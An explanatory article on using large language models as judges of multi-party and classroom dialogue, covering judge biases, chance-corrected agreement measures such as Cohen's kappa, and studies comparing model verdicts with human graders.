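# Language models as judges of multi-party and classroom dialogue

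## How a language model grades a conversation

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, compare or label text. LLMs, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from a vast body of writing and produce text in response to the text they receive. Developers use them as judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because the material often has no single right answer that an ordinary program could check. More and more of that material is conversation, often produced by a model too. In a simulated classroom, for instance, a teacher (a trainee or another model) talks with several students played by a model, and a judge then grades how the teacher handled the discussion.

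A language model's grades often match people's closely on narrow questions but poorly on whole conversations among several speakers. Some researchers think this happens because the models give high scores to polished wording and miss how the speakers respond to each other. Others blame the way developers set up the grading task. Researchers who report good agreement have mostly asked narrow questions, and they see little wrong with using the method for those.

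### What goes in and what comes out

A judge receives one block of text, the prompt. It normally contains instructions, a rubric (the written criteria the judge must apply) and the transcript.

Here is a constructed transcript from a beginners' programming class. The teacher shows a loop over range(1, 5) and asks, "What will this print?" Ana answers, "One to five." Ben disagrees, saying, "It stops at four. Range leaves out the last number." The teacher replies, "Good. Chloe, how would you make it print five as well?" Chloe suggests, "Change the five to a six?" The teacher answers, "Exactly. Let's go on to the next exercise."

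A developer could put quite different questions to a judge about those few lines, and the form of the output follows from the question.

| Question to the judge | Transcripts in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Did the teacher reply to Ana's wrong answer? | One | A label: no |
| How well did the teacher build on the students' ideas, from 1 to 5? | One | A score: 3 |
| In which of two discussions did the teacher build more on the students' ideas? | Two | A preference: the second |
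| Why? (added to any of the above) | One or two | A rationale: the teacher took up Ben's correction but never came back to Ana |

Labels suit questions with few possible answers, and they leave less to the model's judgment than scores or preferences do. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue systems, the judge can answer only yes or no to one question per measure, such as whether one party granted the other's request.

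Others had tried using language models as judges, but the practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the first systematic comparison of LLM judges with human graders. Their test set, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn dialogues, each made up of a question and a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, maths and coding. In one, the user requests a travel blog post about Hawaii and then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 85% of first-turn votes, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%. This is a strong result for short exchanges between one user and one assistant, but classroom dialogue is very different.

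Zheng and colleagues wrote prompts that are still a good example of the instructions a judge model receives. To get a single answer graded, they ask the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model must first write a short explanation and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the number.

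A list of six nouns is a thin rubric, and a fuller one can change the result considerably. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap judges gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive ones when they had the rubric. Without it, scores rose and the judges agreed less with one another. Zheng and colleagues had found something similar with maths problems. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Exams and maths are favourable cases, though, because nearly all of the rubric's effect in the exam experiment came from the official answer, and nobody can write an official answer for a class discussion.

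### One conversation or two, one reply or all of them

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field, write the judge as a function:

$$R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$$

Here the C's are the candidates, meaning the texts under judgment, J is the judge and R is its result. With one candidate the judging is pointwise, and the judge scores or labels a conversation on its own. With two it is pairwise, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. (With more than two, the survey's term is listwise.)

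In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so comparing 6 systems takes 15 pairings and comparing 20 takes 190. Pointwise scoring avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that its scores may shift more than pairwise verdicts when a developer changes the judge model. Pairwise verdicts also show only which of two discussions is better, and both may be bad.

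Researchers also choose how much of the conversation to grade at once. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had graders judge individual replies. At each of 23 exchanges in a negotiation training dialogue, graders saw a human-written reply and a model's reply, chose between them, and later rated both. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), graders read two complete dialogues and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same." Asano, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2025), in *Exploring task formulation strategies to evaluate the coherence of classroom discussions*, also used whole conversations, having GPT-4o assess how coherently teachers led discussions in simulated classrooms.

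The choice matters because some qualities of a conversation depend on more than one reply. In the programming class above, each of the teacher's lines is fine by itself, but the teacher never returned to Ana after she gave a wrong answer. A judge that scores each line separately and averages the scores has no place to record that fault.

Even a judge that grades only one reply needs the rest of the conversation. When Zheng and colleagues split the two turns of MT-Bench into two prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the assistant's earlier answer and sometimes based its verdict on the wrong text. They greatly reduced the problem by putting both complete conversations into one prompt and telling GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

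MT-Bench is multi-turn in a limited sense. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses "multi-turn" for exchanges in which what a model does at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones, and it separates static tests from interactive ones. MT-Bench is largely static because its follow-up question is the same whatever the assistant answers. A live or simulated classroom is interactive. If the teacher had asked Ana how she got to five, every later line might have been different. Two teachers in the same simulated class therefore produce different conversations, which a judge cannot compare turn by turn.

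### Two jobs with one name

In work on simulated dialogue, "judge" can mean either a model that grades a conversation after it has ended or a speaker selector, which decides who speaks next while the simulation runs. A speaker selector receives the conversation so far and a list of the participants, and returns a name, the whole class, or nobody. *EducaSim* (Mohne, Demszky and colleagues, 2026) calls the selector in its classroom simulator an "oracle" and describes it as an LLM judge, though a separate model in the same system analyses the finished transcript.

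When a selector picks the wrong student, the mistake affects the rest of the conversation, whereas a grader's mistake affects only the mark. So a study showing that a model picks plausible next speakers is no evidence that the same model can grade a discussion, and it is best to call only the grader a "judge".

Both jobs require some understanding of how groups talk. Multi-party dialogue is conversation among three or more speakers. The addressee of an utterance is the person or group it is directed to. When the teacher above answers "Good. Chloe, how would you make it print five as well?", she addresses the praise to Ben and the question to Chloe. A turn-taking convention is a rule, stated or understood, about who may speak next and who decides. Two classroom examples are popcorn, in which the student who has just spoken picks the next student, and think-pair-share, in which students think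 alone, talk in pairs and then report to the class.

### Known biases

Position bias is a tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. The bias is smaller in many newer models but has not disappeared. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that their choices departed from an even split between first and second place by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points.

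Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a preference for longer text regardless of quality. In 2023, padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91% of trials and GPT-4 in 9%. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (correlations under 0.011). However, they used a single pairwise rubric, and the answers they tested the judges on, which came from MT-Bench questions, are far shorter than a lesson.

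Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. The evidence is mixed. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 favoured their own text, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no measurable bias either way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. These results may be compatible, since the two papers used different models, tasks and measures. In the second paper, hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so anonymising transcripts looks like a weak safeguard.

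A lenient judge tends to pass work that should fail. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) found similar leniency in judges that decide whether a model completed a task on a computer, with wrong acceptances outnumbering wrong rejections three to one.

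### Measuring agreement

Leniency can also make a plain percentage of agreement misleading. Suppose human graders pass 90 conversations out of 100, and a judge passes all 100 regardless of their content. The judge agrees with the human graders 90% of the time but misses all 10 conversations they failed. For this reason, Google now advises developers to use measures that correct for chance, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

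The usual one is Cohen's kappa, for two raters who assign labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Take 100 conversations. Two raters both pass 70 of them and both fail 10. They split on the other 20, evenly: in 10 cases only the first rater passes the conversation, in 10 only the second. Observed agreement is 80%. Each rater has passed 80 conversations and failed 20, so by chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes chance agreement 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The raters have covered a bit more than a third of the distance from chance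 to perfect agreement, which is a good deal less impressive than 80%. (For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is also 90%, and kappa is 0.)

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa for all 21 of their judges, by 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that gap, since 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when there are two equally common verdicts. The rest probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes every pair that people called a tie. The original MT-Bench figures show how much ties can matter. On first turns, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with ties, while random verdicts would agree 50% and 33% of the time. These figures give kappas of about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. To interpret a kappa, readers therefore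 need to know which labels the raters could choose from and which cases the researchers dropped.

Published kappa values for conversation vary widely. *MP-Bench* (2026) reports 0.646 between a judge and the majority of three people on whether a voice agent behaved appropriately in a group discussion. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found 0.11 to 0.17 for multi-party social dialogue in *Style over Substance*, with judges that included GPT-5.2.

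For numerical scores, researchers often measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much scores vary between conversations with how much raters' scores vary on the same conversation. The ICC is close to 1 when raters give nearly the same score to any given conversation, and close to 0 when their disagreements are much larger than the differences between conversations.

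The meaning of an agreement figure depends on who the raters are and whether it describes one rater or the average of several. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026), three LLM judges scored replies in multi-party dialogues from two datasets. Any two judges correlated only moderately, at 0.51 to 0.68, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the average of all three was 0.82 on one dataset and 0.78 on the other, because averaging cancels some of each judge's noise. That average correlated with human scores at 0.56. Judges can agree and still share an error, which an ICC calculated only from their scores cannot reveal.

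## The case that model judges work when the question is narrow

The case for LLM judges starts from the idea that checking one limited claim about a conversation is easier than holding a good conversation. If a judge has a clear criterion for choosing among a few possible answers, its verdicts should match people's. Someone who holds this view can accept that judges do badly on whole conversations, because "How good was this discussion?" is a broad question.

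### A narrow choice inside a simulated classroom

EducaSim, a Stanford project from March 2026, lets trainee programming teachers practise on a simulated small-group class. The teacher speaks or types, a model plays all the students, and a speaker selector chooses who talks next.

The selector's prompt contains the conversation so far, the teacher's latest input and a list of the students with their personas. Each persona consists of a name, a style of engagement (when and how the student takes part) and a style of speech. The prompt instructs the model to take a teacher's perspective and decide who is most likely to respond. The model returns one student, the whole class or nobody, and if it returns nobody, the screen shows that the whole class is silent. The selector writes none of the dialogue. After it picks a student, further prompts determine whether that student knows enough to answer,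 what kind of right or wrong answer to give, and how to word it.

According to Mohne and colleagues, the earlier training simulator GPTeach and older versions of the chatbot service Character.ai chose the next speaker at random or by fixed rules, so a teacher could call on one student and hear from another.

*Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to decide who speaks next in a simulated classroom. In its system, SimClass, the human is a student, and the model plays the teacher, a teaching assistant and four classmates. A hidden "manager agent" receives the dialogue, the material taught so far and the list of roles. It picks the next speaker and an action, such as the teacher moving to the next slide, and picks again whenever the human speaks or a set waiting time runs out.

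The Stanford team offered EducaSim as optional practice in an online course with 1,300 volunteer teachers and about 20,000 students. EducaSim ran 254 sessions in two weeks, with a median length of 11 minutes. GPT-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, generated the text, and a session cost 5 to 10 cents.

Mohne and colleagues write that the LLM judge "performs well in a confined space" but that conventions such as popcorn can confuse it. They give no figure for how accurately it selects students, so the claim is based only on the developers' observation. Teachers' comments don't establish its accuracy either. One teacher could not get the simulated students to talk at first, then got several replies after greeting familiar faces and admitting to having once hesitated to speak up. This suggests that the judge responded to what the teacher said, but doesn't show that it picked the right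 students.

Zhang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their manager agent either, but they did test GPT-4 on a grading task in the same project. It sorted classroom utterances into nine categories, such as lecturing, praising and asking questions, and its labels matched an expert's in 92 of 100 cases. The expert had also found the other eight hard to label. This is a small piece of evidence for narrow judging, but not for speaker selection.

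### Why checking can be easier than producing

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they are preparing for an important exam and want few distractions. Many turns later, the same user asks whether to start a new TV series. To answer well, the assistant has to find the earlier remark and connect it to a question that looks nothing like it. A judge that is given the remark only has to check whether the reply takes it into account.

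Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the *Locomo-Plus* test from cases like this one. They argue that judging whether a reply respects such a constraint is "substantially easier than generating the response itself". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 25 out of 100 when writing the replies. When it judged replies, its agreement scores with two human annotators were 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.90 between the annotators.

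The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because the test also includes simpler questions of fact. The agreement scores are not broken down by question type, so the judge may have done worse on the hard cases. The one disagreement that Li and colleagues describe in detail concerns a question of fact. Both annotators marked an answer wrong because it didn't match the reference answer, which gave the wrong day of the week. The judge correctly accepted the answer because it matched the dialogue.

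Checking is easier only if the judge has the information it needs to check against. Jain and colleagues asked model judges a seemingly narrow question, whether feedback on a faulty program was valid, and the judges accepted most of the invalid feedback. To answer that question, a judge must find the bug on its own, which is most of the work of writing good feedback.

### Three measured cases

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model makes the right kind of move in a conversation. In one example, a user asks about an idea of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, gets an explanation and replies, "Got it." The right move is then a brief acknowledgment, so explaining the idea again is a mistake even if the explanation is correct.

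The judge uses a list of definitions to label each reply as, for example, "Answer", "Paraphrase" or "Acknowledgment". A fixed rule then determines whether that label passes at that point in the conversation, so the judge never has to decide whether the reply is good.

To check the judge, one person labelled 60 replies without seeing the judge's labels. Mistral Large, the judge in the benchmark, chose the same label as the person in 78% of cases (kappa 0.75), and a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 85% (kappa 0.82). On pass or fail, each model agreed with the person on 57 of the 60 replies (kappa about 0.90). Mistral Large chose a different label 13 times, but this changed the outcome only 3 times. For instance, if a user says "never mind", an apology and an acknowledgment both pass, so choosing one label instead of the other doesn't change the outcome.

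*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) collected 452 spoken conversations of three to eight turns between a person and a voice assistant. In each, the person kept going until the assistant made a clear mistake, such as forgetting an instruction, and then wrote several yes/no criteria for a good final reply, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products". Every model under test receives the same conversation and produces only the last reply, and the judge checks the text of that reply against the criteria.

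Human graders and six judge models produced 1,712 grades each. Kappa ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5 mini came second, also at 0.87, and both small models scored higher than the larger GPT-4.1 (0.81). This fits the earlier finding that a cheap judge with a good rubric can do as well as an expensive one.

The third study, *INSTRUCT-FD*, is the closest to classroom turn-taking. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took voice systems that can listen and speak at the same time and told them how to take turns, for example to stay silent until the user has finished, or to interrupt when the user contradicts an earlier statement.

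The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the instruction, a transcript with the time of every word, and a reference that shows the expected pattern. It turns the instruction into rules, lists who spoke when, checks each rule against the list, and decides whether the system followed the instruction. In one case, a user interrupts the system's explanation of character sketching with "Wait, wait." The system stops almost at once and asks what's up, and the judge passes it.

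Tang and colleagues checked 180 verdicts by hand:

| | Judge: followed | Judge: not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Human: followed | 51 | 13 |
| Human: not followed | 7 | 109 |

The judge was right in 160 cases, or 88.9%. The human labels contain 64 passes and 116 failures, and the judge's contain 58 and 122, so chance agreement is

$$\frac{64 \times 58 + 116 \times 122}{180^2} = 0.551$$

and kappa is

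$$\kappa = \frac{0.889 - 0.551}{1 - 0.551} = 0.75$$

This judge caught 109 of the 116 failures (94%), and it wrongly failed more replies than it wrongly passed. Most of its mistakes came from errors in the automatic transcripts or from misreading the instruction.

### What makes a question narrow

All three studies give the judge a small set of answers, an explicit criterion and one speaker to assess. People also did much of the judging in advance. Moore and colleagues wrote rules for which moves are acceptable, Gosai and colleagues had people write criteria for each conversation, and Tang and colleagues supplied a reference. Preparing this much in advance is harder for a simulated classroom. A developer can ask general questions, such as whether the teacher replied to each wrong answer, but can't write criteria for a particular discussion before it happens.

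EducaSim's selector has a small set of possible answers, but there is often no criterion for which one is right. If the teacher says, "Chloe, what do you think?", the right choice is Chloe, and a developer could easily count how often the selector picks the named student. If the teacher asks the whole class, several students might plausibly answer, and there may be no right choice to compare with. The good results above therefore can't replace a test of the selector.

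Comparing questions within one study gives a better idea of what helps, because the judge and the conversations stay much the same. Four studies allow this comparison. *ToolTurns* (2026) covers assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) covers practice dialogues for a clinical exam in which medical students move between short tasks called stations. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), models help users define problems in computational science, and in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), they write code in conversation with a simulated user. The table includes weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, such as when the judge gives a 2 and a person gives a 3.

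| Study | Question to the judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *ToolTurns* | Did the assistant complete the task? (yes/no) | Kappa 0.68 |
| | Five aspects of dialogue quality | Weighted kappa 0.53 |
| *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* | Score on the exam's own criteria | ICC 0.41 on all stations, 0.85 on those with only a patient |
| | Naturalness, fluency and coherence, 1 to 5 | Correlations of 0.08, 0.46 and 0.76 |
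| *SCICONVBENCH* | "Final resolution" (yes/no) | Kappa 0.64 and 0.70 (two judges) |
| | "Memory consistency" (yes/no) | Kappa 0.20 and 0.10 (same judges) |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* | Naturalness, three-point scale | Weighted kappa 0.70 |
| | Coherence, three-point scale | Weighted kappa 0.51 |

The first two studies mostly support the claim that model judges work when the question is narrow. The clinical result is weaker than it looks, though, because human raters scored only 12 dialogues for language quality and hardly agreed with one another.

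The other two studies show that the form of the answer isn't the most important factor. In *SCICONVBENCH*, both questions are yes/no, but agreement on one of them is close to chance. A plausible reason is that a judge has to compare statements from across the conversation to tell whether a model stayed consistent. Lopsided labels may also be part of the reason, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 84% of the 80 cases but had a kappa of only 0.20 (confidence interval 0 to 0.46).

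Although naturalness is a vague criterion, the judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* matched human judgments of it fairly well. The judge did worse on coherence, and *Dialogue SWE-Bench* attributes this partly to the difficulty of assessing the logical flow of an entire dialogue. The amount of conversation a judge must consider at once seems to matter at least as much as the number of answers it can give.

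### How far the evidence reaches

The validation samples are small. With 57 matches out of 60, the judge's true rate of agreement in *NC-Bench* could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%, and that is agreement with one person. *INSTRUCT-FD* has 180 cases but only 30 for most instructions, and the results vary a lot. Kappa works out at 0.93 for the instruction to listen silently but only 0.35 for the instruction to give brief acknowledgments like "mm-hmm" while the user is speaking. Accuracy on those acknowledgments is still 90%, because the systems almost never managed them and "no" was usually the right answer.

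The judge in Tang and colleagues' study was least accurate on the best system, Gemini, where it was right in 24 of 30 cases. On the weakest system, Freeze-Omni, it was right in 29 of 30. With so few cases the difference could be partly luck, but it makes sense because a system that nearly always fails is easy to grade. Developers, however, mostly need judges for systems that sometimes succeed.

Independent checks would be stronger evidence than a benchmark team's own. Tang and colleagues checked their judge themselves, and Moore and colleagues list their reliance on one annotator as a limitation. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* used five human experts, and Claude Opus 5 matched their majority in 89% of 140 cases. The experts agreed with one another in 77% to 88% of cases. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because the majority view of five people is steadier than any one person's.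 The judge also read the models' text while the experts listened to the recordings, so they sometimes graded different content.

Reply length may still affect scores when the criteria are narrow. Gosai and colleagues found that the number of criteria a model satisfied rose almost linearly with the length of its replies. They reviewed replies from the Gemini models and concluded that those models scored well because of better understanding, not wordiness. That eases the concern for Gemini, but a list of things to mention can still favour a model that mentions everything.

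A developer may also learn little about the rest of the conversation from a correct answer to a narrow question. In *ToolTurns*, models' rankings by dialogue quality correlated only weakly (0.23) with their rankings by completed tasks. A teacher could likewise reply to every wrong answer and still lead a dull discussion.

The three main studies cover talk between one user and one assistant, but *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes with two or three human speakers and an assistant. In one example, a parent asks the assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from their daughter, who later asks about the package. DeepSeek V4 Pro judges the assistant's response in each scene against a few pass/fail criteria. Eleven raters from outside the project agreed with the judge 83% of the time (kappa 0.63) and with each other 79% of the time (kappa 0.56). The raters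 saw the judge's evidence before deciding, which may have biased them towards its verdicts.

Model judges can therefore work on narrow questions when several people are talking. But Xiong and colleagues' judge grades one response by one participant, against criteria that already state who may know what. It doesn't have to assess how the people in the scene respond to one another, and judges have done much worse when asked about a whole conversation among several speakers.

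## The case that model judges grade style rather than interaction

The most detailed evidence that LLM judges fail on whole multi-party conversations comes from a study of casual group chat. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) had people and LLM judges compare the same pairs of conversations. The judges agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. The researchers think this is because the judges favor wording typical of AI assistants and largely ignore how the speakers respond to one another.

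### How the study worked

Samanta and colleagues built a simple simulator to produce the conversations. Given a topic, a model writes three personas and an opening line. For "Collecting and Hobbies", one persona is Arthur, a retired librarian who has collected stamps for over fifty years and dislikes the modern emphasis on what they are worth. Three agents then play the personas. Each agent sees its own persona and the last five utterances, and its prompt asks for a casual reply of up to 20 words, with slang and pauses where they fit. The conversation stops after 12 turns. (The simulator can also use a speaker selector, which is separate from the judges.)

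Six models each wrote conversations on the same ten topics, which range from embarrassing stories to planning an imaginary heist. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro are commercial models. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 30B are open-weight, which means anyone can download them.

Six models make 15 pairings, which over ten topics gives 150 pairs of conversations. The paper also reports 319 comparisons. These are probably individual human annotations, about two per pair, since the reported share of ties (21.0%) fits 67 out of 319.

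Eight people and three model judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) compared the conversations. The judge's prompt contains the topic, the participants and both conversations, followed by three questions. Which conversation sounds more like something real people would say? Which is more interesting, lively or pleasant to read? Which group would you rather go on chatting with? Each answer is A, B or a tie.

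Samanta and colleagues took several standard precautions. They swapped the order of the two conversations and had the judge give brief reasons before its verdict. They also told the judge in the prompt not to let the length of utterances bias it and to consider a tie if the conversations were close. Careless prompting is therefore not an obvious explanation for the results that follow.

### What people and judges preferred

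The judges matched people on 46 to 49% of the pairs. People chose a tie in 21% of cases and the judges almost never did, so by chance a judge would match people on about half of the remaining 79%, or 39.5%. For the lowest of the three judges, kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.46 - 0.395}{1 - 0.395} = 0.11$$

The highest judge reached 0.18. People had a kappa of 0.29 with one another, and the judges had 0.68 with one another.

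Samanta and colleagues go too far in arguing that the human figure rules out an ambiguous task as the cause of the disagreement. People evidently share some preferences that the judges miss, but 0.29 is low and limits how well any judge could score.

The high agreement among the judges also does not show that they are right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) lists 51 test items on which all nine judges chose the same wrong label. At least half of the human annotators chose the right label on 29 of those items.

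The win rates show where people and model judges disagree. Each model appeared in 50 comparisons. The second column gives the average utterance length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

| Model that wrote the conversation | Tokens per utterance | Wins with people | Wins with Llama 3.3 | Wins with Gemini 3 Flash | Wins with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
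| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18 | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

(A tie counts as a win for neither side, which is why the human percentages are lower overall.)

People liked four of the models about equally and Qwen clearly less. With 50 comparisons per model, a gap of a few points among the four isn't meaningful. The judges also ranked Qwen last, except Gemini, which ranked it next to last, so they agreed with people on the one large difference. Their error was to score the other four far apart. A developer who used GPT-5.2 to choose a model would conclude that GPT-5.1 is much better than the rest, but would probably choose the cheapest of the top four based on human ratings.

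Self-preference explains only some of this. GPT-5.2 gave the closely related GPT-5.1 a perfect record, and Gemini 3 Flash gave Gemini 3 Pro 84%, far above the 46% humans gave it. But Gemini 3 Flash ranked GPT-5.1 higher still. Llama gave its own conversations 38%, close to the human figure, and also ranked GPT-5.1 first. GPT-5.2 did not favour every OpenAI model, since it gave GPT-OSS 42%.

Samanta and colleagues print two of the disputed pairs. In one, people found the Llama conversation more natural and preferred it overall. It was a concise exchange with interruptions, while the GPT-5.1 conversation read more like a monologue. All three judges chose GPT-5.1's on both counts. In the other pair, people preferred Gemma's conversation to GPT-5.1's. Two of the judges rated Gemma's more natural but still chose GPT-5.1's overall. That is only one pair, but it suggests that a judge can recognize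 the more natural conversation and still give naturalness little weight in its overall choice.

### Why the judges almost never chose a tie

A judge that never declares a tie gets every human tie wrong, which here means about a fifth of the comparisons. Most of the disagreement, however, comes from pairs where people did have a preference. On those pairs, the figures above imply that the judges picked the same winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

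Samanta and colleagues combined the verdicts by majority vote, which may explain some of the missing ties. A majority vote can count a win for one side even when the verdict changed with the order of the conversations. Such a change is better evidence that the judge couldn't tell the two conversations apart than that one was better.

Such reversals are common when the texts are close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges chose between news summaries of nearly equal length. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24 to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

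Zarei and colleagues then let the judges answer "Equal". DeepSeek V3.1 almost never did, while GPT-5-mini did so in up to 26% of its verdicts. When the judges first wrote an analysis of both summaries on each criterion, they rated the two equal in both orders in more than half of the comparisons. How often a model declares a tie therefore depends a lot on its instructions.

The kind of material also matters. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), model judges chose a tie too often, in roughly 24 to 45% of cases, when comparing how relevant two texts were to a search query.

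Avoiding ties can be useful. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looked at 3,662 pairs of answers that a judge had scored equally although a reference measure favoured one of them. When the judge compared the two answers directly, it nearly always chose a winner, with an accuracy of 78.5%. A casual chat has no such reference. If people see no difference between two conversations, a judge that picks a winner has either detected something they missed or responded to something they don't care about.

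### How much of the preference is length

GPT-5.1 wrote the longest utterances and won most often with all three judges. Samanta and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' win rates against their average utterance length. R², the share of the variation in win rates that length accounts for, ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 across the judges. They conclude that judges use length as a main stand-in for quality.

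Each of those lines is fitted to six points, and the table above shows how much each fit depends on one of them, GPT-5.1. Llama's win rates fall steadily as the utterances get shorter. Its R² is the highest, at 0.94, and hardly changes without GPT-5.1. Leaving out GPT-5.1 cuts R² from 0.74 to 0.26 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.51 to 0.18 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash gave GPT-OSS a win rate of 12% and Gemini 3 Pro 84%, although GPT-OSS wrote slightly longer utterances. Length therefore describes Llama's verdicts well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly favoured GPT-5.1, but the length of its utterances may not be the reason.

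The human verdicts give an R² of about 0.40 on the same six points, but this falls to 0.08 without Qwen, which wrote the shortest utterances and was the least popular.

The differences in length are also small in absolute terms. GPT-5.1's utterances were about ten tokens longer than Llama's, perhaps seven or eight words. The judges didn't know that all the agents had a 20-word limit. If they had, a strict judge could have marked GPT-5.1 down for rambling, since its 31 tokens are probably a little over the limit.

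Zarei and colleagues tested whether length itself causes the preference by equalising the length of summaries. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. The models then rewrote each summary, with a program counting the words, until it was close to a tenth of the length of its article. After this, the summaries differed by about one word on average, and the longer one won 57% of the comparisons. Length, or something that came with it, had produced much of the original preference. Samanta and colleagues have no such control, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate length from other features of assistant-style text, such as formality.

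Results from other kinds of text don't settle the question. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge whose verdicts correlate most strongly with length in group chat, is among the 21 judges in which Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. But Norman and colleagues correlated length with individual verdicts on answers to questions, while Samanta and colleagues used averages for whole models, which cancel out noise and also reflect every other difference between the models.

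The direction of the length bias also varies between judges. Of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three, including a Llama model, favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. Samanta and colleagues tested three judges, none of them a Claude model, so their results are too narrow to show that LLM judges in general prefer longer conversations.

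### The transplant test

GPT-5.1's conversations might be better in ways the annotators missed. Samanta and colleagues put a single GPT-5.1 speaker into a group of Llama speakers to test whether the judges were responding to the conversation as a whole or to GPT-5.1's writing style.

Two sets of conversations used the same ten topics and personas. Llama 3.3 played all three people in the first set, while in the second GPT-5.1 played one and Llama played the other two. Mixing speakers whose replies differ in style and length should make a conversation less consistent, so a judge that grades for consistency should choose the all-Llama version, and one that favors GPT-5.1's writing should choose the mixed version. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair.

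They then compared the same mixed conversations with ones in which GPT-5.1 played all three people. People judged both comparisons as well.

| Comparison | Each of the two judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama speakers against two Llama and one GPT-5.1 | Mixed group wins 10 to 0 | Llama group 33.3%, mixed group 37.5%, tie 29.2% |
| Three GPT-5.1 speakers against two Llama and one GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 group wins 10 to 0 | GPT-5.1 group 38.1%, mixed group 38.1%, tie 23.8% |

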